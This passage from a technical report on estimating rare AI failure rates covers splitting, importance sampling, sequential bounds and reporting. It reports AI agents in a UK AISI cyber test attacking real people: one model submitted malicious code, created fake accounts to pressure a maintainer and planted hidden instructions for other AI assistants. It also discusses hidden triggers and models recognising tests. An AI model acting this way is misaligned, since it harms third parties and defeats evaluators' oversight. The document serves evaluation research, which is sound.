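Multilevel splitting dates from physics calculations in the 1950s. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought it to neural networks. It needs a score that rises as an input approaches failure, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K that ends at failure. With L₀ = −∞,

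P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1)).

A common version works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the next threshold so that a fixed share, say a tenth, score above it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy with a short MCMC run that rejects any step below the threshold.
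5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, and multiply the shares.

If each level keeps a tenth of the samples, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure takes six levels. Eshra and colleagues apply this method, also known as subset simulation, to language model prompts.

If the N inputs at each level were independent, the relative variance of the estimate would be approximately the sum over levels of (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ), where pₖ is the conditional probability at level k. With 1,000 inputs per level and six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, the relative variance is 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of 23 percent. Plain sampling would need about 19 million draws to match that precision. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a 2026 paper on network failures, notes that the product of the estimated conditional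 probabilities is unbiased under this ideal sampling, and that most of its variance comes from the estimates at each level.

In practice, the inputs are not independent, because copies of the same survivor start out identical and a short MCMC run may not move them far apart. If the 1,000 inputs at each of the five later levels provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, their variance terms grow fivefold and the relative standard error rises from 23 to 48 percent. Errors can also carry over from one level to the next, because later inputs descend from earlier ones. An analyst can measure the combined effect by repeating the whole procedure from fresh inputs and comparing the estimates.

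Longer MCMC runs reduce the correlation but require more computation. Webb and colleagues tested a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. They used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 MCMC steps for each, or 10 million evaluations of the network per level. The network has six inputs, and a typical run took about three seconds. The same number of evaluations would require a great deal of computation for a language model that writes a long answer at every step.

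Of the 500 properties checked, 172 could be violated, and splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no violations of the eight properties whose violations were rarest. Where both methods worked, their estimates agreed closely. Keeping half the inputs at each level instead of a tenth introduced some bias and made longer MCMC runs more important. Image classifiers with more input dimensions also needed longer MCMC runs.

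Repeated runs can agree and still all miss the same kind of failure. In Schwarzer and Niekum's grid task, a sample of a thousand starting layouts has a 22 percent chance of including none of the rare trap-filled ones. Even a sample that includes a few could lose them at an early level if their first scores are ordinary. Small MCMC moves might never turn an ordinary layout into one full of traps.

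With language models, it is also hard to find a score that rises before the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers the ideal score for an unfinished response, which is the probability that it will end in failure. Before the first token, that score equals P, the probability the analyst wants to estimate. A second model could learn to predict the score, but its training data would contain only about one failure in every 1/P ordinary runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids unfinished responses by running an MCMC chain over complete ones, though Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured readability in a model trained on simple stories.

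Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to activations instead of text, which gave them a smooth space to search and an obvious score, the target token's lead over its closest rival. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, under a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the two importance samplers and the better form of activation extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models. It tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. Under a loss that heavily penalises underestimates, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate.

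Their chain samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so an error in the tail of that distribution causes an error in the estimate. They traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch rather than to poor mixing of the chain. The sampler may also reach activations that no actual text could produce. For the rarest targets, the benchmark is also uncertain, because an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

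### Triggers that nobody samples

Any method that searches for failing inputs or responses can miss failures outside the region it searches. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it is convinced that the year is 2032. Testers can write fake news articles from that year, but a capable model may spot inconsistencies in them. Importance sampling would then estimate the failure probability as zero, and the importance weights would show no sign of a problem.

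One response is to search more widely. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the analyst can compute the probability ratios. A mixture of several such proposals covers more kinds of failure than a single one, and it can include plain draws from the original model. But only the plain draws bound the rate of failures that the other proposals missed. If importance sampling gives a failure rate of 1 in a million and 100,000 plain draws contain no failure, the 95 percent upper bound is still 3 in 100,000, unless the analyst assumes that the proposals reach every important kind of failure.

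The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to use the model's internals instead. Its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that estimating an outcome's probability can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

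In Hilton's example, a model might have three internal detectors for different signs that the year is 2032, and take a harmful action only when all three respond at once. Testers could randomise names and other details in their articles without ever producing one that convincingly appears to be from 2032. If each detector responded to one article in 1,000, an estimator that treated them as independent would put the probability of the harmful action at 1 in a billion. The developer could then change the model to lower that estimate without knowing the trigger. Lowering an estimate from importance sampling in this way amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which needs examples of the failure.

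Hilton goes further and conjectures the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any quantity random sampling can estimate, some method that reasons from the network's structure will do at least as well, though it may need a hint about where to look. The best support so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which presents a method that beats sampling on simple, wide, untrained networks with random weights. Hilton says that trained models will be much harder, because a method has to find and use all the structure that training created, and that nobody has shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

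David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubts that the approach can work. The Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his series of posts explaining why. One of his objections is that the three detectors may not be independent. If they tend to respond to the same articles, the probability that all three respond together could be as high as 1 in 1,000, a million times the estimate above. How often this happens in deployment depends on the articles people write, and the network's weights may contain no information about that. The Center answers that an estimate needs to be only as good as what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi accepts this as a reasonable standard for a scheming model, which must have some expectation of when it will have a chance to act, but doubts that it helps with accidental failures. He also finds it unclear what "knows"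 means here.

Another objection is that some triggers are nearly impossible to include in any test distribution. A model could be triggered by the prime factors of a large published number that nobody can yet factor. Testers who don't know the factors would include them with astronomically small probability, and a correct estimate of the risk would be just as small. By Matolcsi's account, the Center accepts that this case needs methods beyond its current proposal. His broadest worry is the number of routes to a failure. A model can arrive at the same threatening sentence through countless stories, and if it can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

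These objections are strongest when a developer treats such an estimate as the real failure rate in deciding whether to deploy. An estimate used as a training signal can be much less accurate and still be useful, as long as lowering it also lowers the risk. For now, a developer who needs a failure rate has better evidence for using sampling and stating plainly which triggers the sampler could reach.

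### When the test itself can do harm

Sampling from a variant that fails more often also produces more failures. In the two-outcome example, a test of 1,000 draws from the original model would yield a harmful answer about one time in ten, while the same test on the variant would yield about 500 harmful answers. If those answers contain working instructions for a weapon, the test creates a collection of them. The less safe variant is also a hazard if someone steals or misuses it. For an agent that can send payments or delete files, each failure is an action, and a severe one may be impossible to undo.

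Testers can isolate the agent, replace its tools with simulated ones, and restrict who can see the results. But a simulated environment may change how often the agent fails, especially if the agent recognises the simulation. Reweighting between two models does not correct for that change.

An analyst who uses splitting can take the more cautious option of stopping before the last level. Suppose the last level is a fraudulent payment and the one before it is a completed payment form that the agent has not yet submitted. If every fraudulent payment requires a completed form first, the probability of completing a form is an upper bound on the probability of a fraudulent payment. A test that finds one completed form in 100,000 runs can support a bound on the failure rate without letting the agent send any money.

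## Stating the estimate and using it in a decision

Suppose a developer will release the policy from the clustered example only if Q(1,000) of its regret is no more than 6 units above u. The estimate is 4.8 units above u, which is within the limit. If the analyst treats the 1,000 exceedances as independent, the 95 percent interval ends at 5.5, which is also within the limit. If the analyst counts the 125 clusters instead, the interval ends at 7.3, and the developer should not release the policy on this evidence.

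Only the upper end of the interval matters for this decision. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is a 97.5 percent upper bound, because the other 2.5 percent is for errors in the harmless direction. A one-sided 95 percent bound uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. That bound is 5.4 for independent exceedances and 6.8 for 125 clusters, so the decision still reverses. A report should state which kind of bound it gives, since the choice can change the decision in a closer case.

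A developer who goes by the point estimate will, about half the time, release a policy that lies exactly at the limit. The one-sided bound is designed to hold that chance to 5 percent, but it often fails policies that are below the limit. With 125 clusters, a policy whose true Q(1,000) is 4.8 would pass only about 30 percent of the time. If the estimate stayed at 4.8, the chain would need about 300 clusters, or 48,000 draws, to bring the bound down to 6.

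### Three errors to state separately

The bound of 6.8 allows only for sampling error. The GPD may also be the wrong curve this far into the tail. This kind of error is the main reason Murphy and colleagues' intervals for a bell curve missed the true value too often, even after allowing for the choice of threshold. Estimates from other thresholds and from a second measurement scale give some idea of its size.

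The sample may also differ from deployment. The fitted tail puts the chance of a regret above 6 at about 1 in 2,200. If such regrets were 2.2 times as likely in deployment, Q(1,000) would be 6 and the whole margin would be gone, no matter how long the chain was. For a regret chain, a likelihood that overstates the demonstrator's reliability could easily cause an error of that size. For tests of language models, the 21-fold error in the forecast of GPT-5.4's browser use suggests the error can be much larger.

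Merging these errors into one wide interval would hide which of them more draws can reduce.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary interval assumes that the analyst fixed the sample size before seeing any results. Suppose a team instead stops at the first failure, on run T, and estimates the failure rate as 1/T. If the true rate is p, this estimate averages about p × ln(1/p). When p is 1 in 1,000, that average is about seven times the true rate, because an occasional early failure gives a very high estimate. The upper bound for one failure, 4.74/T, remains valid under this stopping rule and falls below the true rate less than 1 percent of the time. But an interval around the average of many such estimates would be centred on a rate that is too high. The team should instead divide its total failures by its total runs.

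Extending a test until it looks clean does more damage. Suppose a team wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. It passes the model after 1,000 clean runs. If there is one failure, it continues to 1,581 runs, where a single failure gives a 95 percent bound of 0.3 percent, and so on. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.3 percent should pass 5 percent of the time:

| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance of having passed by now |
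|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 1,581 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 2,099 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 2,585 | 3 | 10.8% |

If the team discards each failed test and starts a new one of 1,000 runs, it has a 23 percent chance of passing within five tests.

A wider fixed margin would only delay the problem. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, show that the margin has to shrink more slowly than 1/√M, by a factor that grows with √(ln ln M). If the margin shrinks faster and the analyst keeps checking, the bound is certain to fall below the true quantile eventually.

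They therefore construct confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true quantile at once, at every sample size, with a stated probability. For a one-sided bound on the α-quantile with error probability δ, the analyst takes the sample quantile at the higher level α + f, where

f = 1.5√(α(1 − α)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ and ℓ = [1.4 ln ln(2.1M) + ln(5/δ)]/M.

With 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the bound on the 99 percent quantile that lets you check after every draw and stop for any reason is roughly the 52nd-largest score. The bound for a fixed sample size is roughly the 84th-largest. In the invented distribution where P(score > x) = 10^(−x), these scores are typically 2.28 and 2.08, and the true quantile is 2, so being able to stop at any time makes the bound only modestly looser.

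The number of extra draws needed is much larger further into the tail. For the 99.9 percent quantile, α + f stays above 1 until the sample has about 29,000 draws, so there is no bound before then. A test with a fixed sample size needs 2,995 draws. Howard and Ramdas also give a second formula, tuned to a planned sample size, that is usually tighter in practice, but they don't particularly emphasize extreme quantiles.

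Their guarantee requires independent draws. A red team can meet this requirement by taking the worst score from each independent request and checking after each request instead of each attempt. For a chain, it is simpler to plan a few checks in advance and divide the allowed error among them. With four planned checks at 1.25 percent each, the zero-failure bound is 4.4/M instead of 3/M. Dividing the error works with any bound that is valid at a single check, including one that allows for clusters.

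### Bounds without a tail model

The counting bounds described earlier cover one quantile at a time. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extends them to all quantiles together. It gives each ranked score a lower limit on the share of cases at or below it, and sets these limits so that they all hold at once with 95 percent probability. The limits form a step function below the true cumulative distribution, which gives an upper bound on every quantile, the mean and any tail average.

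Suppose 1,000 independent cases all score 0 on a harm scale with a maximum of 1. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.3 percent of all cases score above 0, and in the worst case those all score 1. The average over the worst 1 percent is therefore at most 0.3/1, or 0.30. For the worst 0.1 percent, the bound is 1, which is already the scale's maximum, so the test doesn't lower it. If the score had no maximum, neither average would have a finite bound.

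The choice of statistic for setting the limits matters in the tail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic allows the same error at every level, 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases, so it gives no useful bound on quantiles above about 96 percent. Snell and colleagues prefer the Berk–Jones statistic, which is more sensitive in the tails, and add a truncated version that concentrates on the part of the distribution the analyst cares about.

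The analyst can also compare several policies by dividing the error probability among them. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose among prompts for a language model, so that the guarantee covers every prompt it accepts. Dividing 5 percent among 20 candidates gives each 0.25 percent, which doubles the zero-failure bound from 3/M to 6/M. An analyst who picks the policy with the lowest of 20 POT estimates, without a similar correction, will tend to pick one whose estimate is low by chance.

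Conformal prediction, a related method, bounds the score of the next case. If the order of the cases carries no information, a new case is larger than all 999 earlier ones with probability 1 in 1,000. That probability is an average over possible samples. In about 5 percent of samples, more than 3 in 1,000 new cases would exceed the maximum, which is consistent with the conformal guarantee. The extreme conformal method of Pasche and colleagues fits a GPD to reach levels beyond the largest score, so it again depends on the tail assumption.

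| | Distribution-free bound | POT |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for independent draws | Holds at any sample size, whatever the tail | Approximate, and only if a GPD fits above u |
| Highest quantile bounded by 1,000 draws | 99.7 percent | No fixed limit, but the error grows |
| Beyond that level | The score's ceiling, or infinity | An extrapolation |
| Effect of clusters of eight | The maximum bounds only the 97.6 percent quantile | Same estimate, wider interval |

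The last row assumes that θ is 1/8. An analyst who overlooked the clusters would report 95 percent confidence that the maximum exceeds the 99.7 percent quantile, when the correct figure is 31 percent. Both approaches therefore require working out how much independent information the sample contains. When the decision depends on a level the sample can reach, the distribution-free bound is better because it needs one fewer assumption.

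### An attack during a test, and its replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

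That leaves one in the 79 runs with other models. The rate was 21 percent for Mythos 5, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 35 percent, and about 1 percent for the other models. The pooled rate of 8 percent is too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the others.

In the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

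Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and used a simulator to answer its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. They first removed wording that misleadingly called real people "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

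A separate test used 100 new simulated scenarios, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts at a challenge.

| Situation for Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Original challenge, real internet | Unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs |
| Replay with 16 clarifications | Attack continued in all 25 |
| The same, plus a section headed DO NOT ATTACK | Attack continued in 3 of 25 |
| 100 new scenarios, five runs each | Attempted to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs |

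Evidence about the maintainer did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, although after about four clarifications it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Only the explicit prohibition lowered the attack rate, and with 25 replays the remaining rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

In the new scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 had three runs in each of 100 scenarios, so its zero-failure bound is 1 percent if all 300 runs are independent and 3 percent if only the scenarios are independent.

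The zero for GPT-5.5 is only partly reassuring, because its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical barriers to an attack, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or scope. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that models like GPT-5.5 could attack more often where attacking is easier.

### What one starting point can show

The replays estimate a conditional probability, as one stage of multilevel splitting does. They measure how often Mythos 5 continues an attack once it has prepared one and is about to begin. The unconditional rate is

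P(attack) = P(reaching this point) × P(continuing from it).

The second factor is close to 1, but only the original runs provide evidence about the first. If one of the 43 runs reached this point, the estimate is 2.3 percent, with an upper bound of about 11 percent. Thousands more replays would hardly change that bound. They also wouldn't show how often Mythos 5 gets into comparable situations in ordinary use, because replays from the same starting point sample only one situation.

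Replays are much better at showing causes. Since they share everything except the edit, a fall from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25 is strong evidence that the prohibition had an effect in this situation.

A different starting point could give different results. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. The evidence did not justify this, since in 18 of the 25 replays another model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen suggested the maintainer was real. Testers who want a rate for long tasks should therefore save many starting points, from different tasks and stages, and count each task as one group.

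### Models that recognise a test

A model's awareness of testing can bias a failure rate in either direction. The test overestimates the risk if the model attacks only because it believes its targets are simulated, and underestimates the risk if the model behaves better than usual because it suspects that testers are checking its alignment.

In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it said 45 percent of the time that it was an alignment test. Later Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks is due to better alignment. In earlier tests, AISI saw no spontaneous attempt by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but could not rule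 out that the models behaved well because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the other models. Astra was right, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret. But analysts should not simply discard such runs, because models sometimes suspect a simulation in real use too. Mythos 5 called the real maintainer simulated during the original incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite a system card in which OpenAI reports simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic.

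A report is more useful if it gives the results both with and without the runs in which the model mentions a test. If a model causes no failures in 300 independent runs but mentions a test in 240 of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent for all the runs and 5 percent for the other 60. Even the 5 percent bound may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the gap between 2 and 45 percent suggests.

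### When crossing a threshold changes the tail

Deployment may also push a system into a state that no test has produced. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a randomly varying parameter a, which could represent computing resources or the intensity of attacks. The system is stable and the loss is zero while a stays below a critical value a*, but if a rises above it, the system jumps to another state and the loss can be very large.

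The tail then depends on how the loss behaves beyond the threshold. Suppose it is largest just past a* and equals (a − a*)^(−b). A loss above y requires a to land within y^(−1/b) of the threshold, so for large y

P(loss > y) ≈ (density of a at the threshold) × y^(−1/b).

This is a power law with ξ = *b*, even if *a* follows a bell curve. A system with no losses below the threshold can therefore have a very heavy tail above it.

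Suppose instead that the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, as (a − a*)^b. A loss above y then requires a to exceed a* by more than y^(1/b), so the loss has a heavy tail only if a does. Perrier's proof assumes the first pattern, but his main example, in which the state grows with the square root of the distance, follows the second. His conclusion that crossings produce a Pareto-like tail therefore does not hold in general, and he offers no data on whether AI systems follow either pattern.

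In both cases, the probability of a crossing is an upper bound on the probability of a large loss, just as the probability of completing a payment form was an upper bound on the probability of a fraudulent payment. If a is normally distributed and a* is four standard deviations above its mean, the crossing probability is about 3 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 runs then has a 73 percent chance of containing no crossing, in which case every loss is zero and there is no tail to fit. If deployment raises the mean of a by one standard deviation, crossings become about 43 times as common. A developer who can identify such a parameter should monitor it in deployment, since a shift in a would be visible long before the losses.

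### What to report

Counts in a report need a denominator that matches the risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, and the fourth case was in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

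Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but this is not a failure rate because the wider search deliberately included many transcripts from unrelated work. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model could reach a real system. All four cases came from evaluations built by one partner, so they are weaker evidence about other settings than four independent failures would be. Anthropic disclosed that its first scan had a gap, which lets readers judge how complete the count is.

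An analyst should write down the target, the threshold rule and the stopping rule before the test begins. The template below is filled in for the clustered example, assuming its analyst did this, and for one set of Mythos 5 replays.

| Item | Regret chain (invented) | Mythos 5 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Q(1,000) of regret, with a limit of 6 units above u | Chance of continuing the attack from one saved point, with 16 clarifications |
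| Source of the sample | One MCMC chain over reward functions | Replays with simulated tools |
| Raw and effective counts | 20,000 draws; 1,000 exceedances in 125 clusters | 25 replays; one starting point |
| Threshold | 95 percent quantile | None; a failure is an attack completed, attempted or prepared |
| Stopping rule | Fixed number of draws | 25 replays of up to 50 turns |
| Estimate | 4.8 | 100 percent |
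| Interval | One-sided 95 percent upper bound of 6.8 | One-sided 95 percent lower bound of 89 percent |
| Checks failed or missing | No second chain for comparison | Model considered whether its tool results were simulated in 9 percent of replays |
| Known gaps | Other priors and levels of trust in the demonstrator not tried; a 2.2-fold error in the tail would use up the margin | Frequency of reaching this point unknown; one challenge only |
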